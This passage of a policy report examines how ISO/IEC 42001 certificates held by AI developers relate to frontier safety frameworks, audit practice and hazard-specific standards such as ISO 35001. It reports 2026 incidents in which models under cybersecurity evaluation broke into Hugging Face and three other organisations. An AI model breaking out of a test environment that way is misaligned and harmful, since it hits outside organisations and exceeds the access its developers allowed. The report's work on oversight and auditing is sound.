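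Microsoft has announced two scopes. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) describes the first, which covers assistants for office work. The second adds Security Copilot and the Azure service through which customers use models from OpenAI and others. According to *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* (Help Net Security, 2026), Microsoft 365 Copilot uses GPT-5 by default and offers Anthropic's Claude models as an option, and outside model providers undergo security and privacy reviews first. Microsoft's auditor can ask how Microsoft vets OpenAI as a supplier, but OpenAI's training runs and biological tests take place at another company. The auditor examined how Microsoft manages the models, though a reader who sees "Azure OpenAI models" in a scope could easily conclude that the auditor had approved the models themselves.

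Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate instead covers the management system for Granite, a family of language models that anyone can download. IBM develops these models itself, so the scope should include training. IBM's certificate is the clearest example of certified model development among the six, although companies use Granite for tasks such as customer service, which are not closely related to the hazards in a frontier safety framework.

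These boundaries probably exist for commercial reasons. Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024) explains that organisations can choose a broader scope but generally scope their certificates around customer-facing services, because customers are usually the ones who ask for certification. A bank that buys an assistant wants to know how the supplier manages that assistant, and has less reason to ask about an unreleased model on a research cluster, even if that model could do far more harm.

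### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic (2025) announced accredited certification "for our AI management system" on 13 January 2025 and said the certificate was available in its Trust Center. In the announcement, Anthropic did not specify any products or models, or its own role. It described the certification as building on existing work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, but this does not mean that Schellman, the certifier, checked whether Anthropic kept to that policy's capability thresholds.

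Anthropic's support site lists the certificate in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and sends readers with consumer accounts elsewhere. That could reflect the certificate's scope or merely how the company organises its help pages. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an industry registry entry, gives a date of 21 October 2025 but no scope.

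A developer can publish its certificate's scope in a footnote. ServiceNow, a business-software company, uses one to state that its certificate covers the management system for its AI agents, tools and utilities, in its role as producer and provider. It also identifies the version of the Statement of Applicability.

OpenAI gives the scope of its AI management system but little else. It writes on its *Security & privacy* page that it "maintains an ISO/IEC 42001:2023 AI Management System" covering its consumer and business products and models, whereas for information security it writes that it maintains certifications. The wording matters because a company can maintain a management system without an external audit. However, a badge on the page reads "ISO 42001 Certified", so OpenAI does appear to claim a certificate.

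OpenAI's pages do not appear to give the date of that certificate. StackPosture, a third-party tracker of company credentials, records on its page *OpenAI* that the certification was confirmed against OpenAI's trust portal on 10 June 2026. OpenAI had therefore claimed the certification by that date, but the tracker relied on OpenAI rather than on a certifier. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards but not 42001, perhaps because nobody has updated it.

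Customers can't look up the scope product by product either. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July 2026, shows which of eight enterprise products fall within SOC 2 (an independent examination of security and related controls), ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. It lists government programmes separately and has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that the page covers security and privacy controls, which auditors assess for particular products, while OpenAI describes its AI management system as covering products and models in general. The missing column is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI has no certificate.

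### Developers without a known certificate

xAI has no known ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The company says in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that it "references" the standard, alongside guidance from the US standards agency NIST and an industry group, but a company can do that without an audit. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows a questionnaire about security controls for Grok, xAI's assistant.

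However, a registry entry that lists no certificate is weak evidence that the company has none. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) also shows a self-assessment, although OpenAI displays an ISO/IEC 42001 badge on its own site. Meta and the Chinese developers are not among the six companies Bologa names, but she doesn't present her list as complete, so it is unclear whether any of them holds a certificate.

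### Training, internal use and dangerous-capability tests

A developer can create catastrophic risk while training a model, using it inside the company or testing it for dangerous capabilities. Only IBM and OpenAI describe scopes that clearly include model development. None of the six developers mentions internal use or dangerous-capability testing in its published scope.

OpenAI's declared role as a producer supports a broad reading of the scope. Schellman, citing ISO's vocabulary for AI, defines a producer as an organisation that "designs, develops, tests, and deploys" products or services that use AI. OpenAI would therefore struggle to exclude the training and testing of a model it intends to sell. It is less clear whether the scope covers a model trained purely for research. Every OpenAI model is covered if "consumer and business" describes only the products, but if the phrase also describes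 the models, a research model is outside the scope until OpenAI decides to sell it.

These descriptions fit internal use less well. A developer may let a new model write code and run experiments for months before any customer sees it, often with access to the company's own systems. The developer is then a user of its own product, and OpenAI's declared roles do not include user. An auditor could still raise internal use, because the impact assessment has to consider the effects of development, but the developer could reply that its internal tools belong to a department outside the certificate's scope.

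Some of Microsoft's internal AI use is part of the management system itself. Help Net Security reports that Copilot product teams use AI agents to help with assessments and reviews, while people make the final decisions, so an auditor checking whether those reviews work has to ask what the agents do.

For dangerous-capability testing, the depth of the audit matters as much as its scope. If the scope includes model development, the duty to assess foreseeable misuse gives the auditor a reason to ask for biological and cybersecurity tests. One auditor might only confirm that a test report exists, while another might ask whether the machines used for the test can reach the internet. An outsider would need the audit report to know how deep the audit went, and of the six companies only Microsoft says plainly that readers can review one. Anthropic invites requests for its compliance documents but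 doesn't list what they include.

### Audits without findings

Three of the six companies have publicised their audit results, and all three report clean audits. IBM completed certification in under three months with no nonconformities. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. Microsoft's 2026 Copilot audit resulted in no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement.

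These results could mean that the companies run their systems well, or that the auditors saw too little to find the faults. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial review, or roughly two to five days or more, depending on how many staff are in scope. The AWS result is therefore favorable evidence about what the auditors sampled in a fairly short visit. Companies also choose which results to announce. A developer with four minor nonconformities could hold the same certificate and would have little reason to publicize them.

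Microsoft's result may be more informative because the company had changed its management system. It had added Copilot Studio, consolidated its review steps and begun to concentrate senior oversight on higher-impact systems, any of which could have caused problems. The audit may have been a surveillance audit combined with an extension of scope, in which case the auditors would not have had to re-examine the whole system. Help Net Security calls it a recertification, but a certificate normally runs for three years and this one dates from March 2025.

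### The 2026 testing incidents

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In both cases the harm came from the developer's own testing, which a certificate could leave out if its scope were limited to customer-facing services.

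Anthropic's certificate was very probably in force at the time. It was announced in January 2025 and would normally run until about January 2028, unless Schellman suspended or withdrew it. For OpenAI, the evidence is the tracker's entry from a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

It is less clear how the certifiers responded. OpenAI's certification pages don't identify its certifier. A certifier must disclose a suspension, a withdrawal or a change of scope, but not a special audit that leaves the certificate intact. If a certifier announced nothing, it may therefore have investigated thoroughly or not at all. Outsiders can at least search Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* by company name to check whether a Schellman certificate is still valid.

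An auditor can record a nonconformity after a breach during testing only if the developer failed to meet a requirement that the auditor can identify. Suppose the developer's procedure requires an engineer to confirm, before each evaluation, that the test machines cannot reach the internet. If nobody did this, that is a nonconformity, and probably a major one if the check was missed for several evaluations. If the engineer did the check but the model found a route that the check could not detect, the developer followed an inadequate procedure. The case for a nonconformity is then much weaker, unless the developer leaves the control unchanged after the breach.

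The misconfigured evaluations reported at Anthropic seem closer to the first case, since somebody apparently set up a test differently than they intended. But an outsider would need Anthropic's procedures to confirm this, and would also need to know whether the certificate covered the test environment.

The incidents are some evidence that certification does not greatly reduce this kind of risk. If certification halved each developer's chance of an incident, and the incidents were independent, incidents at both developers would be only a quarter as likely as without it. However, these two developers attract attention because they had incidents. A fair comparison would also include certified developers that had none and developers without certificates. It would allow for how much hazardous testing each developer does, and for disclosure, because a management system that works should bring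 more incidents to light.

Some certifiers disclaim any promise about performance. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google, issued under the quality-management standard ISO 9001, cites the limits of sampling and disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". Auditors also rely on samples under ISO/IEC 42001.

Outsiders could learn more from the surveillance audits that follow the incidents than they did from the original certificates. Auditors will have specific failures to investigate, and can ask who approved the test environments, what the developer changed afterwards and whether anyone has checked that the change works. The answers will normally go into a confidential report, but OpenAI and Anthropic could release theirs, as Microsoft has done for Copilot.

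## How do frontier safety frameworks differ from certifiable standards?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to look for risks but lets it decide which ones matter. A frontier safety framework starts from a few named dangers, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers publish their frameworks, so anyone can read criteria that a certified company would normally show only to its auditor. But the developer writes and interprets the framework, and can change it.

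### From a named hazard to a release decision

Safety standards define a hazard as a potential source of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies this to AI by treating a model's dangerous capability as the hazard, the release of a weapon as the event and the deaths as the consequence. The capability alone harms nobody, since knowledge of pathogens can help a medical researcher or a terrorist. But a developer can test for it before releasing the model, and so before anyone is harmed.

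OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows a typical sequence, which begins with choosing which hazards to track. OpenAI tracks a hazard only if it has a plausible path to severe harm, the capability behind it can be measured, existing tools don't already make the harm possible, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people could therefore be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but fall short of OpenAI's definition.

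OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each category, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human help once connected to equipment.

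Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. It tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since users may later find better ways to draw it out. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, including laboratory work. These procedures are much more specific than the standard's requirement for "valid" results, and they would help an auditor challenge a developer like Cedar, which made 20 attempts and stopped.

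Before releasing a model that has reached High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff record each path to severe harm, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work and the residual risk. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Critical, OpenAI must also have the safeguards in place during development.

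Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) names four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, AI systems in a position to sabotage high-stakes work, and AI that automates research. Anthropic relies less on checking each model separately, and every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report. The report covers all its publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

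Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is acceptably safe in a stated use. A governance body inside the company must find the case adequate before the model is released externally.

### Where the frameworks and the clauses meet

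| Element of a framework | Example | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the standard leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named hazard | OpenAI's three tracked categories | 6.1.2 risk assessment; 6.1.4 impact assessment | Which hazards deserve most attention |
| Capability threshold | OpenAI's High and Critical; Google's critical capability levels | 6.1.1 risk criteria | Where to draw the line |
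| Model tests | OpenAI's automated tests and deeper studies | 6.1.2; 9.1 monitoring; control A.6.2.4 | Which tests to run and which score matters |
| Safeguards | Anthropic's filters, access controls and protection of weights | 6.1.3 risk treatment; Statement of Applicability | How strong they must be |
| Release decision | Google's internal approval of a safety case | 6.1.3 acceptance of residual risk; control A.6.2.5 | When to refuse |
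| Delay or halt | OpenAI's halt at Critical | No direct equivalent | Whether to stop at all |
| Public reporting | Anthropic's Risk Reports | 7.4 communication; controls in A.8 | How much to tell the public about risk |
| Staff reports of breaches | Anthropic's anonymous channel | Control A.3.3; 10.2 corrective action | Who receives the reports |
| Changes to the rules | Anthropic's board approval and published change log | 6.3 planning of changes | Who approves them and whether they may weaken the rules |

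The main strength of the frameworks is that they can impose specific duties, which is where the standard is weakest. A developer that adopts OpenAI's categories has to test for biological capabilities, for example, and a framework can also require the developer to stop.

The standard is stronger on routine upkeep because it sets requirements for competence, internal audit and corrective action. Anthropic sets detailed expertise requirements for outside reviewers but describes its own assessors only as subject matter experts. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to investigate staff reports of noncompliance and correct what they confirm, but this depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. Under the standard, internal auditors must check for noncompliance even when nobody has reported any.

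Frontier safety frameworks and certifiable standards are now converging. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check its main procedural commitments, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This is similar to a certification body's work. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewer, no accreditation rules govern the reviewer's competence or audit time, and Anthropic's policy does not commit it to publishing the results.

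Anthropic sets stricter terms for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, should not depend entirely on work for AI developers, and must be free to publish their criticism. But the policy requires such a review in only two cases. One is when a report on a model that crosses the automated-research threshold omits information that outsiders would need to judge the report's conclusions. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

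In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. These assessors can examine whether the safeguards work, which a management-system auditor would not normally do.

An auditor would also have to determine which document to audit. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic likewise addresses statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. A certificate that covered "the company's safety framework" could leave out one of these documents.

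### Three commitments under audit

An auditor needs a commitment that evidence can show to be broken. The table applies this test to one commitment from each company.

| Commitment | Evidence of conformity | Evidence of breach | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Publication dates no more than six months apart, and a list of models that matches deployment records | A seven-month gap, or a public model missing from the report | Which internal models pose "significantly" greater risks than earlier ones |
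| OpenAI: halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | A dated standard, and computing records that show no development before that date | A training run between the Critical finding and the standard | When a model counts as Critical, and what counts as development |
| Google: release a model at a critical capability level only after internal approval of its safety case | A safety case and an approval, both dated before release | A release before approval, or with no safety case | What makes a safety case adequate |

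Anthropic's commitment to publish a report at least every six months is easy to audit. If one report came out on 1 March, anyone could check whether the next came out by 1 September. An auditor would need access to the company only to check whether the report omitted a powerful internal model it should have covered.

An auditor can verify that Google's governance body approved the safety case before the company released the model. The approval satisfies Google's commitment even if the case rests on a poor experiment, because Google's own body judges whether the case is adequate.

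OpenAI's commitment was tested on 7 August 2026, when the company determined that its model Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. Many Astra workloads remained paused, but some training and evaluation went ahead because they met new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation.

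OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI was still putting its new security requirements into effect in August, and some Astra training continued, which looks like a breach. OpenAI could respond that the model was only possibly Critical at the time, or that its new rules on isolation and monitoring were the required standard, since the framework does not oblige it to publish one. An auditor would ask who approved those rules and when, and which Astra jobs ran between 7 August and the approval date. Those records would probably settle most of the dispute, but the auditor would still have to decide whether the fact that the model "may" have been Critical was enough to trigger the halt.

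OpenAI also wrote in the April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, which is a weaker promise. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical while still linking to its announcement of the April 2025 version. An expectation works like "should" in an ISO standard, so an auditor could note the missed update but would struggle to record a nonconformity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, is firmer in requiring a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. But under it, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI could skip that step without a breach.

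Even numerical thresholds require judgment to apply. Anthropic's automated-research threshold includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally contribute a threefold gain over a period, the baseline is a ninefold gain, and doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) over the same period. Someone must still estimate the baseline and judge whether automation plausibly caused the acceleration. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledges that it has been difficult to apply.

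Some commitments are easy to audit but reveal little about safety. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, argues that OpenAI's security controls for High models are mostly general principles, such as giving each user the fewest permissions needed, and that it is hard to evaluate a company's security from such a list. An auditor can confirm that staff use two-factor authentication, but only a simulated attack would show whether a capable thief could still steal the weights. The post asks OpenAI to publish the results of such attacks.

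### When the developer changes its own rules

Anthropic missed a requirement of its own policy and then relaxed it. Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found in its first year under the policy, including a round of evaluations that finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

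Under ISO/IEC 42001, lengthening the deadline could be sound corrective action, since it would remove the cause of the lapse if the old deadline was unrealistic. But the next auditor would assess the company against the easier rule, and evaluations five months apart would conform. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapse, since few certified companies would have to publish theirs.

The change of 24 February 2026 was much larger. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed deployment if a model was well below the existing thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place.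 An auditor could have asked whether the model had crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards were in place.

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. It still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

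Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, because nobody yet knows which tests or safeguards those models will need. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

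The argument about competition has force, but Anthropic says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up a firm commitment before competition had forced it to. The replacement is also hard to enforce. An auditor would need evidence of rivals' progress, much of it secret, and would have to show that Anthropic's belief about its lead was unreasonable. If every developer made restraint conditional on restraint by its rivals, they could all continue while each waited for another to stop.

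OpenAI's conduct in August is some evidence against the claim that a developer can't afford to pause alone. The company accepted delays and considerable cost, and it later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But it made these decisions voluntarily after an embarrassing incident, and a two-week pause is little evidence of whether a company could stop for a year while rivals moved ahead.

Certification would not have prevented Anthropic's change. If a developer wrote a rule like Anthropic's old one into its AI management system, releasing a model past a threshold without the required safeguards would be a nonconformity. If the board then replaced that rule with a duty to explain why the benefits justify the risks, the same release could conform, provided the developer wrote the explanation and obtained the right signatures. An auditor would find the plan, board approval and change log in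 order.

Frequent revision also complicates auditing. Anthropic amended its policy four more times between April and July 2026. An auditor who visited in July 2025 and returned in mid-July 2026 would have had to judge each decision against whichever of six versions was in force at the time. Not all the amendments weakened the policy. The 29 April amendment, for example, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and to approve the choice of reviewer.

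OpenAI had loosened its own rules ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but now said it would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. An auditor could quickly confirm the acknowledgement, but might need months and the rival's cooperation to compare the two companies' safeguards.

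### Harm to the company and harm to people

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* attributes part of the difficulty to two definitions of risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety-related standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The paper prefers Guide 51 for frontier AI because the main aim there is to protect human life and physical integrity.

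The choice affects what counts as dealing with a risk. Suppose a developer believes its model could contribute to an attack and buys insurance against the lawsuits. Under ISO 31000 it has treated a financial risk by sharing it with an insurer, but under Guide 51 it has done nothing, since the attack is as likely and as deadly as before. Similarly, a manager who signs to accept the residual risk has treated it under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51. The paper uses "risk mitigation" only for measures that make harm less likely or less severe, which excludes transfer and acceptance.

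ISO/IEC 42001 falls between the two, because its impact assessment requires a company to consider people outside it. The frontier frameworks are closer to Guide 51, since they define severe harm by deaths and damage in the world. But in its Risk Reports, Anthropic weighs that harm against benefits. When it relies on a comparison with rivals, those benefits include the value of keeping Anthropic at the frontier, which is one of the company's own objectives.

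The paper sorts open problems by whether they come from missing scientific consensus, conflict with established risk management, or poor implementation. Anthropic's list of early lapses shows why this matters for certification. Some of its evaluations omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step, which was poor implementation that an auditor could have caught. In one area, Anthropic also failed to show the required sixfold safety margin between its current models and a dangerous threshold, because no available technique could predict the margin with confidence. An auditor could have recorded that failure too, but no corrective action would have produced the missing technique.

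### The missing risk tolerance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) identifies three gaps in developers' frameworks compared with established practice: no well-defined risk tolerance, no quantitative or semi-quantitative assessment, and no systematic search for risks. Its main concern is the lack of a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk the developer commits not to exceed. Without one, risk can keep rising as models become more capable, even if the developer adds safeguards each time.

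One proposal is to set a risk tolerance first and derive pairs of measurable thresholds from it. Each pair has one threshold for a risk indicator, such as a score on a biological test, and one for a control indicator, such as the share of misuse attempts that safeguards stop. When a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the control threshold.

Suppose the tolerance T is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack each year, and r is the yearly chance without safeguards. If stopping a given share of attempts cuts the chance by the same share, the safeguards must stop at least a fraction 1 − T/r of attempts.

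| Test result | Estimated yearly chance without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate score | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| High score | 1 in 500 | 95% |
| Very high score | 1 in 100 | 99% |

If the best available safeguards stop 95% of attempts, the developer should not release a model with a very high test score. Campos and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because few safeguards exist for the worst risks and the developer can mainly vary how capable a model it deploys. An auditor could check the test score, the safeguard results and the arithmetic. The link from a test score to the chance of an attack is the weak point, because it depends on expert judgement and there is no record of past AI-assisted attacks of this kind to calibrate it.

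Campos and colleagues wrote about earlier frameworks, and OpenAI's current framework has parts of this structure. It sets indicative scores for its capability tests and requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. However, it sets no maximum acceptable probability of severe harm, only a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but its policy requires only an analysis and an overall assessment, with no numerical limit.

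Campos and colleagues also call for a named owner for each risk, board oversight of senior management, and an independent audit function that can challenge decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a risk owner but is responsible for the whole policy rather than a single risk. ISO/IEC 42001 could help with the audit function, because a developer can write its risk tolerance into its risk criteria and have auditors check every step that follows from it.

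In their view, regulators should ideally set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A manufacturer can't relax that limit in response to a competitor building a less safe plane.

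## How can a general standard be extended to a specific hazard?

A standards committee, like a regulator, could constrain an AI developer's choice of risk limits. It could do so through a hazard-specific extension, which either adds requirements for one hazard to a general standard or is a separate standard for that hazard with the same structure. These extensions take at least five forms, each with a precedent outside catastrophic AI risk.

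| Form | Precedent | What it adds | How certification works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra controls | ISO/IEC 27017 and 27018, for cloud services | Controls, and advice on using them | As part of an ISO/IEC 27001 audit |
| Extra management requirements | ISO/IEC 27701, for privacy | New duties for the whole management system | With ISO/IEC 27001 until 2025, now also alone |
| Sector requirements | ISO 19443, for nuclear suppliers | Nuclear-safety duties on top of ISO 9001 | A certificate of its own, with extra rules for certifiers |
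| Short amendment | The 2024 climate wording | One required question and a note | As part of whichever standard ISO amended |
| Separate standard | ISO 35001, for laboratory biorisk | A complete management system for one hazard | A certificate of its own |

### Additions to an existing standard

ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security, applies to both banks and cloud providers. A cloud provider rents computing to many customers at once, so it has problems that a bank lacks, such as keeping two customers' data apart on one machine. ISO/IEC 27017 adds controls for cloud services, and ISO/IEC 27018 adds controls for personal data that a public cloud provider processes for its customers. Both are guidance, so a provider lists their controls in its Statement of Applicability, and the certification body checks them during an ISO/IEC 27001 audit. Companies often advertise the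 result as an ISO/IEC 27017 certificate, but the requirements come from ISO/IEC 27001.

A committee could do the same for AI fairly easily, but a developer could exclude the new controls, as it can those in Annex A. Cedar would exclude every control against biological misuse and document as its reason that its 20 attempts found nothing.

Extra management requirements are harder to avoid, because they apply to everyone who wants the certificate. The 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701 added such requirements to ISO/IEC 27001 to cover privacy, and organisations first had to be certified for information security (Smyle, *ISO 27701 Becomes a Standalone Standard*). In October 2025, ISO and IEC made it a standalone standard and removed that prerequisite. A companion document, ISO/IEC 27706, gives new guidance for certification bodies (A-LIGN, *ISO 27701 Updates*). The new edition's annexes map its requirements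 to ISO/IEC 27018 and the EU's data protection law, which helps companies that already follow either (ISO/IEC, 2025).

The revision of ISO/IEC 27701 shows how slowly certified requirements change. DNV's *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released* announced the new edition before the official rules for certification and transition had appeared. TRECCERT's *Transition to ISO/IEC 27701:2025* gives October 2028 as the expected deadline for holders of the old certificate to switch, nine years after the first edition. An AI developer with that much time could conform to an outdated test for several generations of models.

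ISO 19443 adapts the quality standard ISO 9001 for companies that supply products and services important to nuclear safety, such as a maker of reactor valves. Its most useful feature for AI is how it treats auditors. IAF's *Nuclear energy sector ISO/IEC 17021:2015 accreditation of CABs delivering certification* (2023) explains that certifiers must meet both the usual rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and a nuclear supplement, ISO/TS 23406. CEN's *Nuclear sector* (2021), the European edition of that supplement, recommends it as a basis for accreditation, and ISO's *Nuclear sector — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2024) is already the second edition. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, ran a pilot before it accredited Bureau Veritas for this work in November 2022 (*Case study*), four years after ISO 19443 came out.

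Nuclear suppliers also have a strong reason to seek the certificate. The law does not require it, but Nuclear Engineering International's *ISO 19443* reports that customers increasingly demand it, partly because of concern about counterfeit parts. A few reactor operators buy most of these parts, so they can insist on certification. AI models have customers in every sector, and Roberts and Ziosi (2025) point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that this leaves no single firm with enough buying power to force certification on its suppliers.

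The shortest extension is the wording on climate change that ISO added to about thirty management-system standards in February 2024. It requires an organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, with a note that interested parties can have requirements related to it. Nobody needed a new certificate, because auditors raised the question at their next visit. A similar sentence about catastrophic misuse would reach every holder of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate within about a year. But an organisation can meet this kind of requirement by answering "not relevant" and giving a plausible reason.

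### Laboratory biorisk

ISO 35001, *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019), is the closest precedent for catastrophic AI risk, because the worst laboratory accidents are also rare and can harm people far from the organisation responsible. It began as CWA 15793, a workshop agreement that CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, published in 2008. Participants in an open workshop can approve such an agreement themselves, without the national votes that a full European standard needs. CEN revised the agreement in 2011 and issued guidance on it in 2012. ISO then used it as the basis for ISO 35001, so laboratories had eleven years to try the approach before it became an international standard.

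The standard applies to any organisation that works with, stores, transports or disposes of hazardous biological materials, except laboratories that test food. It covers biorisk, which includes both accidents and attacks. ISO defines biosafety as the practices that reduce unintentional exposure or release, and biosecurity as those that reduce theft, misuse and deliberate release. An AI developer also faces both kinds of risk because its staff may misconfigure a test and an outsider may steal the model.

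Many of the clauses have familiar titles, such as policy, internal audit and management review. The rest are much more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001:

| Subject | What ISO 35001 has clauses on |
|---|---|
| People in charge | A biorisk management committee, a biorisk management advisor and scientific management |
| Staff | Worker health, behaviour and personnel reliability |
| Materials | An inventory, decontamination, waste, transport and transport security |
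| Buildings and equipment | Commissioning, decommissioning, maintenance, calibration and physical security |
| Emergencies | Scenarios, training, exercises and simulations, and contingency plans |

These subjects give an auditor physical things to check. If a laboratory's inventory lists 40 vials of a dangerous virus, the auditor can ask a technician to count them. If the freezer holds 38, the laboratory has to explain the missing two, however good its policy is. The auditor can also ask when staff last rehearsed responding to a spill, who took part and what the laboratory changed afterwards.

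ISO 35001 does not set specific limits on laboratory work. Each laboratory establishes its own risk criteria, and the standard makes no other document compulsory. Patricia Olinger, who led the working group, describes it in Manufacturing Chemist's *Why we need ISO 35001 for COVID testing ... and more besides* as based on performance evaluation and "not a technical document". The limits come from national biosafety rules, which set out which pathogens a laboratory may hold, who must license or register it, and how much containment each kind of work needs. In the United States, for example, a laboratory must register with the federal government before it can possess certain listed pathogens and toxins. The law would not allow a laboratory to grow one of those pathogens on an open bench, even if the work met the laboratory's own risk criteria.

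This division of labor is probably the main reason not to copy ISO 35001 directly. A laboratory auditor can treat the national rules as a minimum and focus on whether the laboratory manages its work well. AI has few comparable rules on what a developer may build or release, so a separate AI standard modeled on ISO 35001 would require the developer to have a committee, an inventory and regular exercises but still let it decide how dangerous a model may be.

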